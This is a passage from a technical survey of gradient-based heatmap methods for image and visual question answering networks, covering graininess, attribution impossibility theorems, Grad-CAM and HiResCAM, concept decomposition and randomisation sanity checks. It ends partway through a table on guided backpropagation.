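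Balduzzi and colleagues also derived how fast the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls with depth. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active. They assume that each input activates half of the ReLUs in a layer and that both inputs activate the same quarter, as would be expected if each input activated ReLUs independently at random. At each layer, only half of the paths active for one input stay active for the other, so the two inputs share 1/2ᴸ of their active paths after L layers. Because the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated and only the shared ones contribute to the correlation between the gradients, which is therefore also 1/2ᴸ.

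In a residual network, a path can also take the shortcut, which is open for every input. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance by 1 + ½ = 3/2, so the correlation falls to ¾ of its previous value with each layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and spread, slows the decay much further in these networks. In the table, β scales down each layer's contribution relative to its shortcut.

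| Network | Correlation after L layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | (3/4)ᴸ | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | roughly 1/(β√L) | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | roughly 1/(β√L) | 0.7 |

The short formula is too crude for the last row, where it would give 1, so the 0.7 comes from the fuller calculation.

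The proofs cover fully connected networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training and call its effect on training an open problem. They also checked convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Across batches of 256 images, the gradients in two-layer networks had a visible cluster structure. This structure quickly disappeared with depth in plain networks but was still apparent in a 50-layer residual network.

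The result may not apply to heatmaps for two further reasons. The assumption about shared switches describes typical pairs of inputs, but two nearly identical photographs share many more. More importantly, the correlation compares gradients at different inputs, whereas a heatmap looks grainy when neighbouring pixels of the same image have very different gradients, so shattering makes graininess plausible but doesn't prove it.

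### From sharp transitions to grainy maps

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, try to supply the missing link. They measure graininess by breaking a heatmap down into waves of different fineness, much as one would break a sound down into pitches. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, the expected frequency is

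EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

A map made of broad, soft patches has a low expected frequency. One whose neighbouring pixels differ at random has a high one.

Their main theorem shows that when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as pixels in photographs are, this measure of very fine detail in the gradient map reflects how sharply the network's output responds to changes in pixel values. Roughly, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same brightness, so moving across the picture is a little like moving along the brightness scale, and a gradient that changes abruptly with brightness will also change abruptly from pixel to pixel. The theorem concerns only the highest frequencies, and the argument relies on kernel methods, which only approximate real networks.

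Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the idea by replacing each ReLU with a smoothed version:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/s) · ln(1 + eˢˣ)

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of a smoothed ReLU with sharpness parameter s climbs gradually, and more steeply as s grows, so the function approaches an ordinary ReLU. In one experiment, networks that differed only in s were trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. Each dataset had ten random starts, and training stopped at the same validation accuracy so that differences in performance would not explain the result. On average, sharper activation functions gave grainier maps on all the datasets. This is good evidence that at least part of the graininess comes from the network, since the gradient was computed the same way throughout.

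They then asked what happens when a heatmap method makes the picture smoother. SmoothGrad is a clear case. Averaging the signed gradient over noisy copies of an image gives exactly the gradient of another function, namely the network's output averaged over the same noise. The smoothed map is an accurate description of this blurred stand-in, or surrogate, and not of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

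G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

where f is the network and f̃ the surrogate. Most methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so in practice they use the change in expected frequency as a proxy. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on Imagenette, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. The smoothed network has s = 0.9.

| Method | ReLU network: expected frequency | ReLU network: gap | Smoothed network: expected frequency | Smoothed network: gap |
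|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On the ReLU network, the methods that produce the least grainy maps also depart furthest from the plain gradient. In the smoothed network, even the plain gradient is less grainy than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network.

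The proxy is a weak measure of faithfulness because it compares only how grainy two maps are. A map with the right amount of fine detail in the wrong places would have a gap of zero. The plain gradient also has a gap of zero, by definition. Integrated Gradients has a small gap, but it measures contribution rather than sensitivity and may well rank the pixels differently from the gradient.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that depth had little effect on graininess and shortcuts only a slight one, whereas both matter enormously in Balduzzi and colleagues' theory of shattering. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the two teams measured different things, Mehrpanah's in trained networks and Balduzzi's mostly in untrained ones. They agree better about batch normalisation, which made trained networks' maps much grainier and broke up the pattern of switches in plain untrained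 networks. The spectral account fits vision transformers less well. It predicts smoother gradients with GELU, a softer activation function than ReLU, but a transformer with ReLUs had slightly smoother ones.

### Noise or a property of the network

Researchers still routinely smooth their maps. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, average over 50 copies of each image with 10% noise, to reduce noise and make the heatmaps "more visually appealing". If Mehrpanah and colleagues are right, some of what this removes is part of the gradient itself, not measurement error. They cite earlier work in which networks sometimes relied on individual pixels.

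But a true gradient can still be a poor guide to how much a pixel matters. Suppose a network's output contains a tiny ripple, 0.001·sin(10,000x). The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.001, yet it changes the slope by up to 10. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input removes the ripple's effect and loses nothing of interest. In the eight folded layers from the beginning of this section, a change of one brightness step can move the output from 0 to 1. Yet with enough noisy copies the average slope is close to zero, so SmoothGrad would make the pixel look unimportant. The plain gradient is erratic in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the pixel and measuring the output.

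Whether graininess is an error therefore depends on the size of the change being considered. A plain gradient correctly describes the network's response to infinitely small changes, while SmoothGrad reasonably summarizes the average response to changes about as large as its noise. It is therefore misleading to present the smoothed map as a cleaner picture of what the plain gradient shows. Making the network itself smoother avoids this problem, but smoother networks performed worse when Mehrpanah and colleagues trained them without a cap on accuracy. Retraining also doesn't help someone who wants to explain a network already in use.

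### Gradients that change when the behaviour does not

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that the gradient of an answer's score does not reflect how the network answers, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same function of the input to every score can change their gradients while leaving all the probabilities unchanged.

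Take a network with two answers and the scores

S₁ = 2x₁ and S₂ = 2x₂

The gradient of S₁ is (2, 0, 0), and a third input, x₃, plays no part. Now add 10x₃ to both scores. The probability of the first answer was

P₁ = e^(2x₁) / (e^(2x₁) + e^(2x₂))

and the new factor e^(10x₃) appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. The network gives the same probabilities for every possible input, but the gradient of S₁ is now (2, 0, 10). A heatmap of either score would show x₃ as by far the most important input, although it has no influence on the answer. The gradient of the probability does not have this problem. When x₁ = x₂ it is (0.5, −0.5, 0), both before and after the change. The gradient of the difference S₁ − S₂ is also unaffected.

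Training does not correct the problem either, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the problem on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score, which left the output probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change. This is a proof of concept on a few pictures with a deliberately altered network. The objection also applies to the VQA maps of Selvaraju and colleagues, who used scores, but not to those of Goyal and colleagues, who used probabilities.

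Score gradients often highlight the object in a photograph, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier's scores also form a rough, unintended model of what images of each class look like. If a higher score means a more typical image of a dog, the gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical, and these concentrate on the dog. To test this, they trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. They added a training term to one network that pushed its implicit model closer to real images, and a term to another that pushed it away. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked as least relevant with the average colour and measured the remaining accuracy. Maps from the first network did better than those from an ordinary network, and maps from the second did worse.

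In a further test, Srinivas and Fleuret used maps from all the networks to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's input. Maps from the network with the improved image model identified the ordinary network's irrelevant pixels better than its own gradients did. That would be strange if a gradient map mainly reflected how one particular network reaches its decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for interpretation. However, the experiment supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the extra training also changed how smooth the networks were.

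Using probabilities instead of scores does not fully solve the problem. When the network is very confident, the gradients of its probabilities are near zero, so small disturbances can dominate them. A low, rapid ripple like the one above can also distort gradients. Which option works better depends on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark* (2024) compared the two and found probabilities better for methods related to Grad-CAM and scores better for those related to Integrated Gradients. Results for simpler gradient methods fluctuated.

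### An impossibility theorem

Integrated Gradients does not rely on the slope at a single point, so it seems to avoid some of these difficulties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that it has a different weakness, in a theorem that covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the network's output from the reference. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

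Three functions of a single pixel show the problem. The pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the reference is black, or 0.

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.4)

C(x) = 0.8 − x + 2·ReLU(x − 0.4)

| Function | Output at 0.8 | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient | Change in output if brightness rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | +0.1 |

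With only one input, completeness means the score equals the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. A and B have the same score, yet brightening the pixel raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. C is identical to A near the actual image, but its score is zero because its output is the same at 0 as at 0.8. An input can therefore have a positive score even if increasing it lowers the output, and a score of zero even if the output depends on it.

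The theorem generalises this to a test. A user sees an input's score and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output changes when that input varies by up to δ, for example "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity and specificity are the user's success rates on the two kinds of network, each taken for the least favourable network of that kind. For any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores,

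specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the heatmap and flips a coin has a rate of ½ on both, which already reaches this limit.

The first assumption is that the input can vary around its actual value and that the reference includes values more than δ away from it. A black image normally meets the requirement on the reference, except at pixels that are already nearly black. The second assumption is that the class of possible networks contains functions with any given behaviour near the image and simple straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, and each kink in B and C requires one ReLU.

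The theorem shows that a complete and linear attribution score does not justify conclusions about the network's behaviour near the image, though the score still correctly divides the total change from the reference. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is not quite accurate because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and linearity. Grad-CAM in a VQA network, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient are generally not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them, but that does not guarantee that they are reliable.

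The inequality also concerns the worst case over a class of networks, and training might favour networks for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples and varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range. They then checked whether the heatmap scores predicted whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed substantially. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

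The image experiment tested individual pixels, ten from each image, so its result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it may seem. People usually look at a heatmap to learn about a region, such as a hydrant. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but these experiments do not show how well a region's brightness predicts the effect of changing the whole region.

The usual methods still recover the behaviour of linear models exactly. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to an input. One can also always query the network directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether ten pixels matter, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. They assume a limit on how steeply the output can change, and count the pixels as mattering if changing them by 5% changes the output by more than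 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so testing a whole photograph would be infeasible without some way of grouping the pixels.

### Replies to the theorem

Some of the replies accept the result and question the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness and linearity, together with the rule that an input with no effect must score zero, leave very little freedom. For a smooth function, any method that obeys all three and does not react too strongly to small changes in the function gives

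score = gradient × (input − reference) + remainder

These methods differ from Gradient×Input by a remainder whose size depends on how strongly the function curves, so for a nearly linear network they are all close to Gradient×Input. The bound on the remainder also grows with the number of inputs, so for photographs it may permit large differences between methods. A new family of methods keeps only the linearity requirement and is built from simple step functions.

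*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem depends on complex functions and offers no way forward. Neither objection is entirely fair, because the counterexamples are simple and repeated queries do work. The paper's own proposal, to score groups of inputs, is more useful. It proves that when inputs are correlated, scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, while scores for groups can succeed. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so this supports scoring regions of an image.

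*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that an input can safely be dropped if its SHAP scores are small on average over a suitably extended set of examples. A small score in one heatmap doesn't justify dropping the input.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) is the most direct attempt to say when gradients help. It calls an explanation of a network's prediction informative if it narrows down the network's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. If the network could be any differentiable function, a gradient is never informative, because it only fixes the slope at one point and the function can bend immediately afterwards. If there are known limits on how steep the function is and how sharply it can curve, the gradient does constrain the predictions on nearby inputs.

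This fits the evidence on graininess, because a limit on curvature also rules out the sudden changes of slope that make maps grainy. Günther and colleagues note that networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their input often have gradients that people find easier to interpret. They suggest telling users how stable a network is along with the explanation. Their proofs are for tabular data, and they leave the consequences for image classifiers to future work.

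## What is lost when many channels become one heatmap

The gradient of an answer's score at an inner layer has far more values than a heatmap can show. VGGNet's last convolutional layer has 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, so the gradient has 100,352 values and the heatmap has 196. Making the heatmap requires choosing how to turn 512 numbers into one at each location, even if every gradient perfectly describes the network's behaviour.

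### Sums, maxima and norms

The usual ways to combine channels are the sum, the sum of absolute values, the largest absolute value and the norm (the square root of the sum of squares). When the numbers are gradients, each measures the effect of a different small change to the features at a location. The sum is the effect of raising every channel by the same amount. The absolute sum is the largest effect if each channel can move up or down by that amount. The maximum is the largest effect of moving one channel alone by that amount. The norm is the largest effect of moving the feature vector a fixed distance in any direction.

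With invented gradients for three channels, the four choices disagree about which location matters most.

| Location | Channel gradients | Sum | Absolute sum | Maximum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, −4, 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 5.7 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| C | 0, 0, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Location A has the strongest gradients, but they cancel when summed across channels, so A appears blank. The other three reductions rank A first but differ on B and C.

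Cancellation is sometimes correct. If the numbers are contributions to the score, +4 and −4 do sum to zero. But the map then looks the same there as at a location the network ignores. Absolute values avoid this but mix evidence for and against the answer. Cancellation also grows with the number of channels. If 2,048 terms had equal size and random signs, their sum would typically be about 45 times the size of one term, so about 98% of the absolute total would cancel. Real gradients are not random, and benchmarks with known answers have since measured how much the choice between signed and absolute values matters in practice.

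### Grad-CAM's average

Grad-CAM also adds up the channels, but first it averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid. For example, one channel might have activations of 1 and 3 at two locations, with gradients of 1 and −0.5.

Average gradient: (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

Grad-CAM: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

Location by location: 1 × 1 = 1 and −0.5 × 3 = −1.5

Grad-CAM gives the second location three times the value of the first, although the second counted against the answer. If the layers above are linear, this channel lowered the answer's score by 0.5 in total, but its Grad-CAM values add up to +1.

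In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) trace the error to the single weight per channel. This weight can rescale a channel or reverse all its signs, but it cannot reverse the sign at just one location.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that makes this error easy to see. They trained a variant of VGG16 on ImageNet and permanently cut the classifier's connections to the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last grid. Cells in the upper rows also depend on pixels further down, so the network lost access only to the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image. It still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 90.4% without the cut. The test images were 100 composites, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class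 in the hidden strip, and 100 generated pictures of stacked animals.

Any brightness in the hidden strip is an error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this error by dividing the norm of the heatmap inside the strip by the norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated pictures. A uniformly bright map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM scored around 20%. They use no gradients but also give each channel one weight, which suggests that the single weight causes the error, not the gradients.

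### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's repair, HiResCAM, drops the average and multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same location:

H(location) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aᵏ(location) · Aᵏ(location)

As in Grad-CAM, a final ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the two-location example becomes (1, 0). On the network with the hidden strip, HiResCAM scored exactly 0 because the gradient at every disconnected cell is zero.

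HiResCAM also comes with a guarantee. Suppose the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer. The score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant b, and the gradients are exactly the weights. Before the ReLU,

S = b + Σ over locations of H(location)

so the map divides up the very sum that produced the score. The guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer and only with one fully connected layer after it. ResNets and DenseNets average each channel over the grid before that layer, which makes the gradient the same at every location. In their standard form, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM therefore give identical maps, and the averaging error cannot occur at the last layer. With several layers after the grid, as in VGGNet and the 2015 VQA network, Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for either method. HiResCAM is then Gradient×Input applied to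 an inner layer, and it misses saturated features for the same reason.

Draelos and Carin ran experiments on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects, using variants of ResNet and DenseNet that meet the condition. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the correct ones in all 20 categories, and HiResCAM's in none. But they computed the correct maps with HiResCAM's own formula, so its perfect result adds no evidence beyond the proof.

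On these networks, Grad-CAM made more plausible maps than the other method, although it was less faithful. Five crowd workers judged each of 250 pairs of maps, and for most categories they more often said Grad-CAM's highlighted area was bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. With the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1%).

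HiResCAM still adds up the channels, so evidence for and against an answer can cancel within a cell. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) avoids one kind of cancellation by using the sum of a channel's squared gradients to weight it. The channel in the example would get 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. But the method also sets negative gradients to zero before building the map, so evidence against the answer does not appear there either.

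### One total per region

From 2017 onwards, VQA models often replaced the grid with a list of objects. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) used an object detector to draw boxes around objects and other conspicuous regions, then used the question to set an attention weight for each box. This design won the 2017 VQA Challenge. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) tried a fixed 36 regions per image and a variable number up to 100. Each region is described by 2,048 numbers, so 36 regions give 73,728 gradients for a single answer.

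Those 2,048 numbers describe several properties at once. Anderson and colleagues trained the detector to predict both the kind of object in a box and its attributes, such as its colour. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) reports that the detector covers 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes. *Pythia v0.1* (2018) explains that the numbers are also averages over a 7 × 7 grid inside the box. This averaging removes position within the box before anyone computes a gradient, so no map over these regions can separate a hydrant's yellow cap from its red base unless each has its own box.

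Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, measure the importance of a region r by adding up the gradients of all its features v:

α(r) = Σᵢ ∂S/∂vᵢ(r), for i = 1 to 2,048

Wu and Mooney use the same total, but with the answer's probability in place of S. Both teams needed the total for training, but it also serves as a heatmap over the boxes. It measures how S or the probability would change if all 2,048 features rose by the same amount, which no ordinary change to an object would cause.

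The table below shows a hydrant's region when the answer is "red". The numbers are invented, and each feature has a single clear meaning, which real features rarely have.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Value × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red colour | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Hydrant shape | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Metal surface | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | | 0.1 | 2.6 |

The gradient total is close to zero, so the hydrant looks irrelevant even though its colour decided the answer. Multiplying the gradients by the feature values gives a total of 2.6, so the region shows up, but another region could reach 2.6 through its shape alone. "What color is the hydrant?" and "What is the red object?" are about different properties of the same box, but the correct map could be the same for both.

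Wu and Mooney chose not to multiply by the feature values. They argue that the product reflects only the attributes an object already has and ignores others that might appear in test data. That is a sensible reason when training a model for new images, but not when explaining an answer already given.

### Cells and receptive fields

A bright patch is also less precise about position than it looks. In a map from VGGNet's last convolutional layer, each cell colours a square of 16 × 16 pixels, but the cell's numbers depend on a much larger area, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of this area for a chain of layers:

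r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and sₗ is the filter's stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. For VGG-16 they report a receptive field 212 pixels wide after the last pooling layer, and the same formula gives 196 for the convolutional layer just before it. A heatmap cell that colours 256 pixels can therefore depend on 196 × 196 = 38,416 pixels, about 150 times as many. In deeper networks the receptive field is wider than a 224-pixel photograph, at 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. In these networks, a bright cell on the hydrant could partly reflect something on the far side of the photograph.

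Pixels near the centre of the receptive field affect the cell more because more paths lead from them to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape and that the effective area is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Colouring the square under the cell is therefore often a fair approximation, though it is not guaranteed to be one for a particular image.

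The network with the hidden strip shows how wrong the approximation can be. HiResCAM correctly gave zero to the nine disconnected rows of cells. Stretching the map over the photograph left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although the network lacked access only to the bottom 24%. The rest of the blank area, 37% of the image, could still affect the answer through cells higher up.

Box-shaped regions have a similar problem. The detector crops each region from a feature map rather than from the photograph, so a region's feature values can carry information from outside its box. Boxes can also overlap, so that the same pixels contribute to several scores.

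### From where to what

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse heatmap over a cat does not show why the network chose "tiger cat" specifically. Guided Grad-CAM uses guided backpropagation to bring out stripes and pointed ears, but guided backpropagation would highlight those features for almost any category, so their appearance is weak evidence that the network relied on them.

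Concept-based attribution is an attempt to show what the network detected, which even a perfectly sharp heatmap leaves out. It rewrites the list of activations a at a location as a sum of directions d, each of which should correspond to something a person can name:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here zⱼ is the amount of concept j present. One simple way to score a concept is to multiply this amount by the rate at which the answer's score changes along the concept's direction:

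contribution of concept j = zⱼ · (dⱼ · ∂S/∂a)

Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations (3, 1) and gradients (−1, 4) at one location. HiResCAM assigns this location a value of −3 + 4 = 1. If the direction for "red" is (1, 1) and the direction for "metal" is (1, 0), the activations are one part red and two parts metal. Red then contributes 1 × (−1 + 4) = 3 and metal contributes 2 × (−1) = −2. Separate maps for each concept would show these positive and negative contributions, which the single heatmap combines into a value of 1.

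The split depends entirely on the chosen directions. A different set that reproduces the same activations would divide the total differently, and the arithmetic gives no way to tell which set is right. The formula also still contains the gradient, with all its weaknesses. Fel, whose CRAFT method extracts concepts automatically and then estimates their importance, shows that the estimation step in such methods implicitly relies on the attribution methods used for heatmaps.

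Much recent work finds the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Single channels often respond to several unrelated things, but researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this on image models that represent a photograph as a set of small patches. A captioning model described each patch. A language model then used the captions and a feature's activations from five images to guess what the feature stood for. From that guess, a language model predicted the feature's activations on other images. A feature scored well if the predictions correlated with the real activations.

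Chiaburu and colleagues found that standard quality measures, such as sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Their score depends on how good the captions are, so it is not conclusive for any feature. Still, sparsity and accuracy are clearly not enough to show that the parts of a decomposition mean anything to a person. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) notes that features from existing autoencoders partly mix concepts, and attributes this to training that rewards only reconstruction and sparsity.

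Another approach, GRACE, describes images using a fixed vocabulary (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026, *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*). It compares the list of numbers representing a whole image or video with the lists for a large set of terms, then approximates it using a few of those terms, in a way that keeps similar images similar. GRACE improved agreement with human perception by 10.6% on one benchmark. Its features don't need to be labelled afterwards, but a property missing from the vocabulary cannot appear in the explanation. Because the decomposition covers the image as a whole, it shows which concepts are present but not where they are. It may also include concepts that the model did not use for a given answer.

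In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) keep both the features and their locations in the image. They used a vision-language model, which generates text from images and text. They trained the part that passes image patches to the language model so that the patches fit features already labelled for text. By changing the features at particular patches, they could then remove an object from the model's perception or replace it with another, without altering the rest of the scene. Removal improved by 35% and replacement by 47% over vision-only baselines. Because these tests change the features and observe the result, they are stronger evidence than a plausible label alone. But this model was trained to make its features readable, and the features of an existing model may not match words as well.

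## Tests that change the network or the image

Researchers can test a heatmap by changing the network or the image and computing the map again. They do not need to know the true importance of any pixel. A faithful map should change when what the network has learned changes, and stay the same when the network's behaviour stays the same. A map can easily meet one of these requirements without explaining anything about the network. Random dots would be different every time, and a line drawing of the photograph would never change.

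### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to check the first requirement. In the cascading test, they replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and recomputed the heatmap. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left. In a layer-by-layer version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

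They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. They trained each network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images these networks did no better than chance. If a heatmap reflects the relation between images and labels, it should look different for a network trained on shuffled labels than for one trained on the true labels.

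Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight tests on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scrambling it in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST. They used the same two networks for the label test. They compared maps by the rank correlation of their signed values and of their absolute values, by edge direction, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all of these measures.

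Adebayo and colleagues report that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray as for an untrained copy. When a network was trained on digits with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but they still covered most of the digit and would have looked sensible to anyone who did not know the labels were shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

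Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided maps identical when early layers were scrambled. In their own runs, the maps still stayed the same when they scrambled the last layer, so the failure is real but concerns the later layers. Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 were in the high-similarity group with the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may partly explain that score.

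### Maps that keep their outline and lose their signs

Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input gave mixed results. In Adebayo and colleagues' ImageNet example, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after they randomized several blocks of the network. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high for absolute values, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

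Multiplication by the image explains this. In a picture of a digit, a fifth of the pixels might be white, with value 1, and the rest black, with value 0. Multiplying this picture by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two products that are zero at every black pixel, so they share an outline. If positive and negative gradients are equally common, the average rank correlation of the two products is 0 for signed values but 0.98 for absolute values, so comparing absolute values makes two unrelated networks look almost the same.

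In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the difference between the image and the reference, in Integrated Gradients. For an Inception network, removing the factor roughly halved the SSIM between the original map and those of the scrambled network. For BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, scrambling the network changed the maps with or without the factor. A word's score is a sum over many numbers with no visible pattern, and positive and negative terms cancel.

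They recommend comparing maps with and without the factor, which is good advice, but including the factor is valid. Relative to a black reference, a black pixel contributes nothing to the output of any network, trained or untrained, so a correct map of contributions must leave it blank. The outline of the object is therefore not evidence of what the network learned.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

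Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show how guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable picture from a network with no training. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU and a random output layer. For one patch y of the image, the backward pass gives

map of the patch = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, over all filters with wᵢ · y > 0

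where wᵢ is a filter and vᵢ is the weight from that filter to the chosen answer. The ReLU is on only for filters that point within 90° of the patch, if one thinks of both as arrows. In the ordinary gradient, vᵢ is negative as often as it is positive, and the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative terms. What remains is a sum of filters that all lean towards the patch, with positive weights. Their sideways parts cancel, so with enough filters the sum points in the direction of the patch itself. The map is then approximately a copy of the image, whichever answer it is meant to explain.

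The effect appears in a small two-dimensional example with eight filters of length 1, spaced 45° apart starting at 0°, and a patch at 22.5°. The filters at −45°, 0°, 45° and 90° are active, and two answers give them opposite weights.

| Answer | Weights of the four active filters | Direction of ordinary gradient | Direction of guided map |
|---|---|---|---|
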